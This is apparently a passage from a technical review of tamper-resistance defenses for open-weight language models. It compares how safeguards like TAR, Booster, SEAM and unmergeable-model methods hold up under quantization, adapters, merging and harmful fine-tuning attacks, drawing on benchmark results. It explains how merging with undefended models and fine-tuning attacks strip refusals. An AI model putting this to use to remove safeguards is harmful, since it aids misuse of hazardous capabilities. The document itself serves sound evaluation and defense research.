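The multiplier is 1 in most directions, so most of the adapter's effect is unchanged. The defense enlarges the 25 strongest directions in the matrix, where a multiplier of 10,000 shrinks the adapter's effect by the same factor. Whether the adapter still works depends on how much it relied on those directions. The calculation also assumes full precision.

An old adapter could also weaken the safeguard. Training on ordinary instructions often weakens refusals, and an adapter from such training includes that change. Booster's flat loss, SEAM's opposed gradients and the gradient-blocking layer are all meant to act while someone trains the protected model, and loading a finished adapter involves no training. TAR might do better because it trains the model to behave safely after its weights change, but its simulated changes all come from attacks on the protected model.

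These are predictions based on how the defenses work. Testing them directly would take little compute. Researchers could load a few popular adapters onto the protected and undefended models, then compare the models' accuracy on the adapters' tasks and their answers to harmful requests.

### How merging dilutes a safeguard

Most merging methods start from the difference between each fine-tuned model and a common base, often called a task vector:

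$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i s_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

With two models and coefficients of 0.5, this is a plain average. More elaborate methods first remove small or conflicting changes.

Averaging the weights of a defended model and a model fine-tuned from the same undefended base keeps half of each model's change from the base. For example, if a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.62 after the defense is applied, and 0.52 after the base is instead fine-tuned for translation, the merged weight is 0.57. The defense contributes 0.06 of the 0.07 increase over the base, and the translation training contributes 0.01. If the user averages the defended model with three undefended ones, only a quarter of the defense's change remains.

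If every model in the merge descends from the protected one, a plain average keeps the whole safeguard, apart from what fine-tuning has removed. But if a user subtracts the undefended base from two protected models and adds the differences back to that base with coefficients of 0.3 each, the merged model keeps only 60% of the protective change.

A model may keep refusing harmful requests until a merge shrinks the weight change behind those refusals below some level, and then quickly stop refusing. Losing half of the change therefore doesn't mean that the model complies with half of all harmful requests, and only testing can show what a given merge does.

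### Safety after ordinary merges

Researchers were already concerned in 2024 that merging models could weaken their safety constraints. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hammoud and colleagues from that year as one source for this risk. Later results suggest that the risk depends heavily on what people merge.

*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested all ten pairwise merges of five task-specific models. The merged models complied with almost none of the plainly worded harmful requests, as one would expect when the source models all have the same safety training.

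Merging a safety-trained model with its own base gives a different result. People do this for benign purposes, such as correcting a model's confidence, which instruction training can make less accurate. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their base versions in varying proportions. As the base's share grew, scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell to around the base model's level, roughly 43% to 60%. WMDP scores hardly changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%.

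The flat WMDP scores are not evidence that knowledge restriction survives merging, because neither model had such a restriction. The paper also argues that these merges add no new risk, since anyone can already download the less safe base model. That argument would not hold for a developer who publishes only the protected weights. It also doesn't address the risk to customers of a company that deploys a merged chatbot without knowing that its refusals have weakened.

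Users who want to keep a safeguard can choose a merging method designed for that purpose. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes SafeMERGE, which merges only selected layers to preserve a fine-tuned model's safety. The survey still presents merging medical models without compromising their safeguards as an open challenge.

Even basic merging experiments are missing for models with tamper-resistance defenses. TAR, Booster and SEAM leave the model's architecture unchanged, so merging software would accept their weights, but it is unknown whether the merged model would be useful or safe. Spectral deformation and the gradient-blocking layer add parts that ordinary models lack, so the usual weight-by-weight average has no matching weights for those parts.

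### Models built not to merge

Some researchers design models to break when merged. They do this mainly to protect the work of people who share fine-tuned models, though they also mention safety.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unmerging*, use the fact that different weights can compute the same function. In a Transformer's attention layers, the model multiplies queries by keys, so a developer can insert any invertible matrix $R$ and its inverse between them:

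$$(XW_Q^\top R)(R^{-1}W_K X^\top) = XW_Q^\top W_K X^\top.$$

If the query and key weights were single numbers, 2 and 3, their product would be 6. Changing them to 20 and 0.3 keeps the same product, so the model works as before. But averaging the two versions gives weights of 11 and 1.65, whose product is about 18 instead of 6.

Their method, MergeLock, does this with a different random matrix for each layer and attention head, and treats the values and outputs the same way. In tests on a small image classifier, merging two ordinary models gave an average accuracy of 85% across all pairs of eight tasks. When one model in each pair had MergeLock, the average was about 6%. Trying to line up the weights before merging raised it only to 11%. The same step almost completely removed the protection of an earlier method, PaRaMS, raising accuracy from 10% back to 85%.

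MergeLock does not affect the protected model's accuracy, but the experiments used image classifiers and Flan-T5, an older text model. Llama and Qwen rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text before multiplying them, and most choices of $R$ would not cancel out with that rotation in between. The method would need changes for these models, although the part that handles values and outputs should carry over more easily.

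Jang and colleagues' method, TRAP², trains the incompatibility into a model or adapter instead. Merging usually shrinks each adapter, for instance to half its strength in an average of two. TRAP² therefore trains an adapter $\Delta W$ to work at full strength and fail at other strengths:

$$\min_{\Delta W}\ L(W_0+\Delta W) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\ne1}\big[w(s)\,L(W_0+s\,\Delta W)\big],$$

where $w(s)$ gives more weight to small values of $s$. On eight image tasks, protected and ordinary adapters had the same average accuracy on their own, 88.1%. When the experimenters merged one protected adapter with seven ordinary ones by adding task vectors, accuracy on the protected task was 23.1%, compared with 48.3% in a merge without protection. The original classifier, with no adapter at all, scored 42.5%.

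TRAP² also worked on Llama-3.1-8B with two sets of math problems, where the protected adapters performed well alone but very poorly when merged. On the image tasks, TRAP² also worked with QLoRA.

*Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral. Its method, MergeGuard, lowers the accuracy of merged models by up to 90% and the protected model's accuracy by less than 1.5%.

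### What honest users lose

The most obvious drawback is that nobody can merge these models, including users the owner would have been happy to help. With MergeLock, the owner can make exceptions by sharing the secret matrices with chosen users, who can then restore the original weights. TRAP² has no such key, and the TRAP² paper suggests including a note in the download that the adapter may not work in merges.

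When Jang and colleagues merged a protected adapter with an ordinary one, accuracy often fell on the ordinary adapter's task too. Someone who merges a dozen downloaded adapters could have trouble finding the one responsible for the drop. Fine-tuning on relevant data helped only partly. Merges with a TRAP² adapter averaged 45.5% afterward, compared with 56.9% for unprotected merges.

TRAP² also interferes with loading a single adapter at reduced strength, which users sometimes do when its full effect is too strong. In Jang and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of TRAP² adapters collapsed at half strength, while ordinary adapters remained fairly stable.

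Adapters made before a model was locked with MergeLock would probably also fail. When Jang and colleagues applied MergeLock's transformation to adapters but left the base model unchanged, average accuracy fell from 88.1% to 6.3%. Loading an old adapter onto a locked base model creates the same kind of mismatch.

These methods could in principle stop a safeguard from being diluted, since merging with an undefended model would produce a useless model instead of an unsafe one. Which merges fail depends on where the developer applies the lock. If everyone fine-tunes the same locked base model, all the descendants share its altered coordinates and should merge with one another normally. Users would lose only merges with models derived from the unlocked version. If the developer locks each fine-tuned model separately, no two of them will merge.

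Neither arrangement is designed to make harmful fine-tuning harder, and none of these papers measures refusals or hazardous knowledge. A developer who wanted that protection would have to combine an unmergeable design with a tamper-resistance defense, and the large weights that some locks create might make the combined model hard to quantize.

### Which combinations researchers have tested

In the table, "unknown" means no one has reported testing the combination. If only one of the two questions has an answer, the entry gives that answer.

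| Defense family | Quantization | LoRA adapters | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning (RMU, NPO) | Tested: model works; safeguard fails at 4 bits, mostly survives at 8 | Safeguard failed in attacks; benign use unclear | Unknown |
| Unlearning built for rounding (SURE, MASC) | Tested: safeguard mostly survives at 4 bits; SURE loses permitted knowledge | Unknown | Unknown |
| Simulated attacks (TAR, PATCHER) | Unknown | Mixed: TAR resists adapters unevenly; PATCHER learns less with them | Unknown |
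| Alignment-stage defenses (Vaccine, Booster) | Unknown | Tested: simple tasks learned; protection weakens with longer training | Unknown |
| Self-destruction (SEAM, CTRAP) | Unknown | Tested: CTRAP learned simple tasks; SEAM kept its refusals in one benign run | Unknown |
| Spectral deformation | Failed: model becomes unstable | Failed: training diverges, though tests used only harmful data | Unknown; added layers prevent a direct average |
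| Gradient-blocking layer | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; added layer prevents a direct average |
| Data filtering | Safeguard survived in a small-scale equivalent with novels and news | Tested: adapters can teach the missing subject | Unknown |
| Unmergeable models (MergeLock, TRAP²) | TRAP² works with QLoRA on image tasks; otherwise unknown | TRAP² works at full strength only; MergeLock fails when applied to adapters alone | Fails by design |

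## Resistance and capability in common tests

Researchers who introduce a defense usually choose their own attacks, models and benchmarks, which makes their results hard to compare. For example, Tamirisa and colleagues used MMLU to measure TAR's effect on capability, while Huang and colleagues used accuracy on movie reviews to measure Vaccine's. Several newer studies test many defenses against the same attacks and measure both resistance and general capability. These studies are the best available evidence on the trade-off, although they don't measure adaptability.

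### Dominance and the trade-off curve

One defense dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect that matters and better in at least one. A developer has no reason to choose a dominated defense. The defenses that no other defense dominates make up the trade-off curve.

Suppose four models have the following made-up scores out of 100, where higher is better:

| Model | Resistance | General capability | Adaptability |
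|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 10 | 65 | 60 |
| Defense X | 70 | 62 | 15 |
| Defense Y | 55 | 60 | 56 |
| Defense Z | 50 | 58 | 50 |

Y dominates Z, so there is no reason to choose Z. In a test that ignored adaptability, X would also dominate Y. With all three scores, Y stays on the curve because it is much easier to fine-tune than X. Y is the best choice for a developer who needs an adaptability of at least 50, but the two-score test would have eliminated it.

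Adding a measurement can return a defense to the curve, but it cannot remove one unless two defenses tie on the original measurements. A test of resistance and capability alone can therefore reject a defense too early. It can also keep a defense on the curve even if no user could fine-tune the model it protects.

Most defenses have adjustable settings that affect their scores. For instance, TAR's two published loss weights gave quite different combinations of resistance and MMLU accuracy. A study that tests only one setting per defense may miss much better ones.

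### How TAMPERBENCH compares models

For TAMPERBENCH, Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Six attacks fine-tune the model on harmful data, using full fine-tuning, LoRA, French translations or one of three kinds of "jailbreak-tuning", which adds a fixed phrase or framing to the training examples. Two fine-tune it on harmless book passages. The last attack optimizes the numerical representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

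Each fine-tuning attack is run on each model 40 times with different settings. The reported score comes from the most harmful resulting model that lost at most 10% of its MMLU-Pro score. Without this limit, the selected model could comply with every request but be nearly useless. One attack on Qwen3-8B lowered its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

The limit is relative to the model just before the attack, so it does not count any ability that the defense has already destroyed. If the undefended original scored 0.45 and the protected model scores 0.18, an attack that leaves the model at about 0.16 still counts as successful, although an attacker would have little use for a model that weak.

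At least one attack raised the StrongREJECT harmfulness score of each of the 21 models above 0.74. Five of the models were protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released. The model protected with CRL kept the undefended model's MMLU-Pro score of about 0.45, but its average harmfulness after malicious attacks was 0.85, the same as without a defense. An earlier abstract by Hossain and colleagues described CRL, under the name Triplet, as often the most robust and capability-preserving defense, but the final paper no longer makes that claim.

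TAR was the most resistant of the five. It lowered the harmfulness of the worst attack from 0.88 to 0.76, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was only about 0.18. After malicious attacks, the TAR model refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model.

The refusal rate matters because a model can get a low harmfulness score either by refusing or by writing poor answers. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The two refused about equally often, but the smaller model's harmful answers were less specific and convincing. TAR's higher refusal rate shows that at least some of its resistance comes from refusing rather than from writing poor answers.

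The size of TAR's advantage depends on the grader. The main results use GPT-4o-mini with a scoring guide. When Hossain and colleagues used a smaller model trained to imitate those scores, TAR's average harmfulness after malicious attacks was 0.41, compared with 0.76 without a defense.

### Why TAR's loss looks larger here

TAR lowered the MMLU-Pro score by about 27 points, more than twice the 12.6-point drop on MMLU that Tamirisa and colleagues reported for the biosecurity version.

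Part of the difference comes from the answer format. The TAR model gave no answer letter in 22% of its responses, often writing out the text of an option instead, and the automatic grader marked these responses wrong. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 percentage points of the loss to this in their main text. In their appendix, using a language model to grade the full responses raised the score by 6 points, from 18% to 24%. About 20 points of the gap remain under either estimate.

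Guessing also gives a higher score on MMLU (25%), where questions have four options, than on MMLU-Pro (about 10%), where they have up to ten. Counting only accuracy above guessing, TAR kept 70% of the undefended model's score on MMLU and, even with the more lenient grader, about 40% on MMLU-Pro.

TAR may also have damaged the model's writing more than its knowledge. Hossain and colleagues' prompt contains worked examples with reasoning, so the model has to write out its reasoning before it answers. In LLM GAT, a public collection of 64 models for comparing eight unlearning methods, TAR scored 0.54 on MMLU, close to the figure in its own paper. But on MT-Bench, which tests conversation, it scored 0.12 on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, compared with 0.78 for the undefended model. TAR was also the most resistant of the eight methods. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of *Deep Ignorance*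 because it was expensive and delicate to run, and they cite earlier work that found its text markedly disfluent.

Differences in subject matter probably explain little of the gap between the MMLU and MMLU-Pro results. TAR's own MMLU figure excludes subjects close to the restricted field, while MMLU-Pro includes biology, but only as one of 14 subjects.

The results may also depend on which version of the model was tested. After finding restricted text in their retain data, Tamirisa and colleagues released a corrected biosecurity model, TAR-Bio-v2, in October 2024 and asked researchers to use it for evaluations. Hossain and colleagues used weights released by TAR's developers but do not name the version. They compare its loss with the published figures for the biosecurity version, which suggests that they used a biosecurity model. If so, they tested how well the model kept its refusals, although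 its developers had trained it to withhold knowledge of biology. The test would then be better evidence of TAR's effect on capability than of its resistance.

### Defenses built from scratch

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, mostly with the settings from each defense's original paper. This is fairer than comparing the released models because each defense starts from the same three models.

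| Defense | General capability | Average harmfulness after malicious attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | MMLU-Pro falls from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 on the Llama models | 0.70 or higher |
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Varies; Booster loses 0.14 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Within 0.04 of undefended on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
| TAR | Loss not stated for this version | 0.79 instead of 0.85 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct; no effect on the other two |

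Booster lowers Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by a third and adds almost no resistance to strong attacks.

The CTRL and T-Vaccine models score slightly below chance on MMLU-Pro, so they must often fail to answer the question at all. CTRL is a defense that rewrites training data in wording more predictable to the model, on the theory that safe answers tend to be predictable. The CTRL model kept repeating an answer from one of the worked examples in the prompt. Ordinary training on the same data without the rewriting led to the same problem, so CTRL's approach probably did not cause the low score. Different data or training settings might avoid it.

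T-Vaccine models also copied the examples in the prompt or stopped before answering. Without examples, they refused too often and still scored only 0.07. But when Hossain and colleagues checked their T-Vaccine code on Llama-2-7B, the protected model reached 91.2% accuracy on a user's task after fine-tuning, close to the 92.4% in the original paper. The base models differ, so the comparison is not direct, but it suggests that a protected model can do very badly on general questions at release and still learn a simple task. If so, a low capability score would be a poor predictor of how well a model adapts to fine-tuning.

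### Better settings reduce the loss

A defense designed for one model may do badly on another simply because its settings no longer fit. While building the defenses, the experimenters trained CTRL for 5 passes over the data instead of 50, because 50 made the model forget too much, and raised SDD's learning rate fortyfold, because the original rate had little effect.

They then searched for better settings for Booster and TAR-V, a simplified version of TAR that simulates one attack step instead of 64. They tried to minimize harmfulness after a weak LoRA attack of at most 64 steps, in which 2% of the data was harmful.

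The new settings reduced the loss of capability in five of six cases, even though the search did not optimize for capability. The drop in MMLU-Pro shrank from 0.14 to 0.08 for Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 0.13 to 0.07 for TAR-V on the Llama-3-8B base model. Resistance to the weak attack generally improved too, so many of the original settings were probably worse on both measures than other available settings. A search that also optimized for capability might reduce the loss further.

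The evidence is limited. If tuning made no difference, at least five of six comparisons would favor it by chance about one time in nine. Each MMLU-Pro score comes from 560 questions, so its margin of error is about four percentage points.

With tuned settings, Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. But after a full-strength LoRA attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for both defenses on all three models, with or without tuning. Tuning made the loss of capability smaller, but a developer worried about determined attackers would still lose some capability and get almost no protection in return.

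### Capability during an attack

Zloczower and colleagues tested six defenses on four models and measured capability and harmfulness at 21 points during each attack. Continued harmful training weakened every defense to some degree. Their capability score is the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests with 600 questions in total. In TAMPERBENCH, TAR lost points for not following the answer format. Zloczower and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer letters, but their score can therefore miss damage to the model's writing.

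The table shows three results at the highest learning rate. Vulnerability-aware alignment (VAA) is a safety-training method that perturbs the weights and emphasizes the refusals that harmful training erases most easily.

| Protected model | Capability at release | Capability after attack | Harmfulness after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2-7B | 0.451 | 0.537 | 0.393 |
| VAA on Qwen3-8B | 0.455 | 0.255 | 0.241 |
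| VAA on Zephyr-7B | 0.425 | 0.378 | below 0.07 |

The attack made the Vaccine model both more harmful and more capable than the version ordinary users downloaded. Training on harmful answers adds little general knowledge, so Vaccine's safety training had probably suppressed abilities that further training could restore. Benign fine-tuning might restore them too, but Zloczower and colleagues did not try it.

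After the attack, Qwen3 defended with VAA did little better than guessing. This is a partial success for the defender, even though VAA was not designed to ruin the model.

VAA on Zephyr is the one clear case in which a defense held throughout the attack. The protected model's harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any of the three learning rates. But its capability score before the attack was 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model, so VAA itself had removed more than half of Zephyr's accuracy above guessing.

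The experiment cannot show that strong resistance requires a loss this large, although TAR shows a similar pattern, because it includes only one setting of VAA for each model and one run at each learning rate. A weaker setting might have kept most of the resistance and much more of the capability. But Zloczower and colleagues chose VAA's settings with a score that rewarded both low harmfulness and high capability, so there may be no easy improvement. They used the same 600 questions to choose the settings and to measure capability, so the reported capability could be slightly too high.

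Small differences in this study deserve little weight because, with 600 questions split across four tests, chance could move a score by about four points. The 24-point loss on Zephyr is far outside that range.

### A single score for a whole attack

A defense that holds for 400 steps before failing is better than one that fails at step 50, but a test that looks only at the end of the attack gives them the same result. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, propose a measure that takes the whole attack into account, the tamper resistance integral:

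$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt.$$

Safety is the error rate on WMDP's biosecurity questions after $t$ steps, and capability is average accuracy on three general tests. The published scores are evidently averages over the attack, since they all lie between 0 and 1.

The TRI multiplies safety by capability at each step, so a model gets no credit for being safe at one time and capable at another. Suppose a model is perfectly safe but useless for the first half of an attack, then perfectly capable but unsafe for the second half. Its average safety and average capability are both 0.5, so multiplying the averages would give 0.25. Its TRI is zero, which is more sensible because the model was never both safe and capable.

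Dahlgren and Muhamed attacked 11 models for 500 steps with four kinds of biology training data, testing them every 100 steps. The table gives the scores for the models most relevant to defenses. Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model while disturbing its hidden states. Representation rerouting is another name for circuit breaking.

| Model | TRI |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, undefended | 0.358 |
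| Llama 3 8B with LAT | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

The TAR model came last, with an average safety of 0.917 and an average capability of 0.144. These numbers suggest another formatting problem. Guessing on WMDP would get 25% of the questions right, for a safety score of 0.75, but the TAR model got only about 8% right. Its capability score was also lower than guessing would give, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. A model that guessed on every question would have a TRI of about 0.19, higher than TAR's.

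Dahlgren and Muhamed's example configuration lists TAR-Bio-v2, so the contaminated retain data in the first release probably does not explain this collapse. The result fits TAMPERBENCH's finding that the TAR model often left out the answer letter. The collapse is strong evidence that TAR makes a model less usable, but weak evidence about how much knowledge the model retains.

The other defenses' scores are too close to rank. Changing the batch size from 8 to 4 lowered the undefended Llama 3.1 model's score by 0.022, more than the gap between that model and either LAT or representation rerouting. The comparison also uses Llama 3.1 as the baseline, although the defenses started from the older Llama 3.

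A single number also doesn't show the balance between safety and capability. A model with a safety of 0.8 and a capability of 0.4 has the same product as one with a safety of 0.5 and a capability of 0.64, but a hospital and a biosecurity agency would choose differently between them. Dahlgren and Muhamed also publish separate curves for safety and capability, which are more useful for such a choice.

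### Who has measured adaptability

None of these tests measures how well a protected model learns a new permitted task. TAMPERBENCH's benign fine-tuning runs measure only harmfulness and general capability. Evidence on this kind of learning comes from separate papers, most of them by the people who designed the defenses.

| Study | Resistance | General capability at release | Learning a permitted task, compared with an undefended model |
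|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Nine attacks with searches | Yes | No |
| Zloczower and colleagues | One attack at three learning rates | Yes | No |
| Dahlgren and Muhamed | Four attacks | Yes | No |
| SEAM paper | Its developers' own attacks | Yes | Yes, on one model |
| ILU paper, which also tests TAR | Brief retraining on unlearned data | Yes | Yes, on six tasks |
| CTRAP paper | Its developers' own attacks | No | Yes, on three simple tasks |
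| Vaccine, Booster and Antibody papers | Mostly mild attacks | Little or none | Yes, one fully benign experiment each |

The SEAM and ILU papers come closest to covering all three parts of the trade-off. Neither used attacks as thorough as TAMPERBENCH's, and they tested different models and tasks, so their results cannot be plotted on one curve.

This gap matters less for defenses that fail. If strong attacks make a protected model almost as harmful as the undefended one, the defense offers little protection from determined attackers, no matter how easily the model learns benign tasks. The common tests support this conclusion for most of the defenses they cover, at least for refusals in models with up to about 8 billion parameters.

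For defenses that do resist tampering, leaving out benign fine-tuning is a serious gap in the tests. Spectral deformation would look close to ideal on resistance and general capability alone, but it is likely to block benign fine-tuning too. Conversely, T-Vaccine could be wrongly dismissed because the defended model does very poorly on MMLU-Pro, even though it may still learn simple tasks.

A model's general capability score does not reliably reflect all of its existing abilities. Hossain and colleagues compared several benchmarks across 48 combinations of models and attacks. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores for conversation, instruction following, math and coding usually fell by that much too. But scores on LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research skills, were uncorrelated with MMLU-Pro scores. A biosecurity safeguard could therefore make a model less useful to legitimate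 biologists without lowering its MMLU-Pro score much.

The common tests could measure adaptability by modifying an existing experiment. TAMPERBENCH already fine-tunes every model on harmless book passages. Researchers could replace these with a task that the undefended model does badly at first, search for the settings that best teach each model the task, and record accuracy throughout training.
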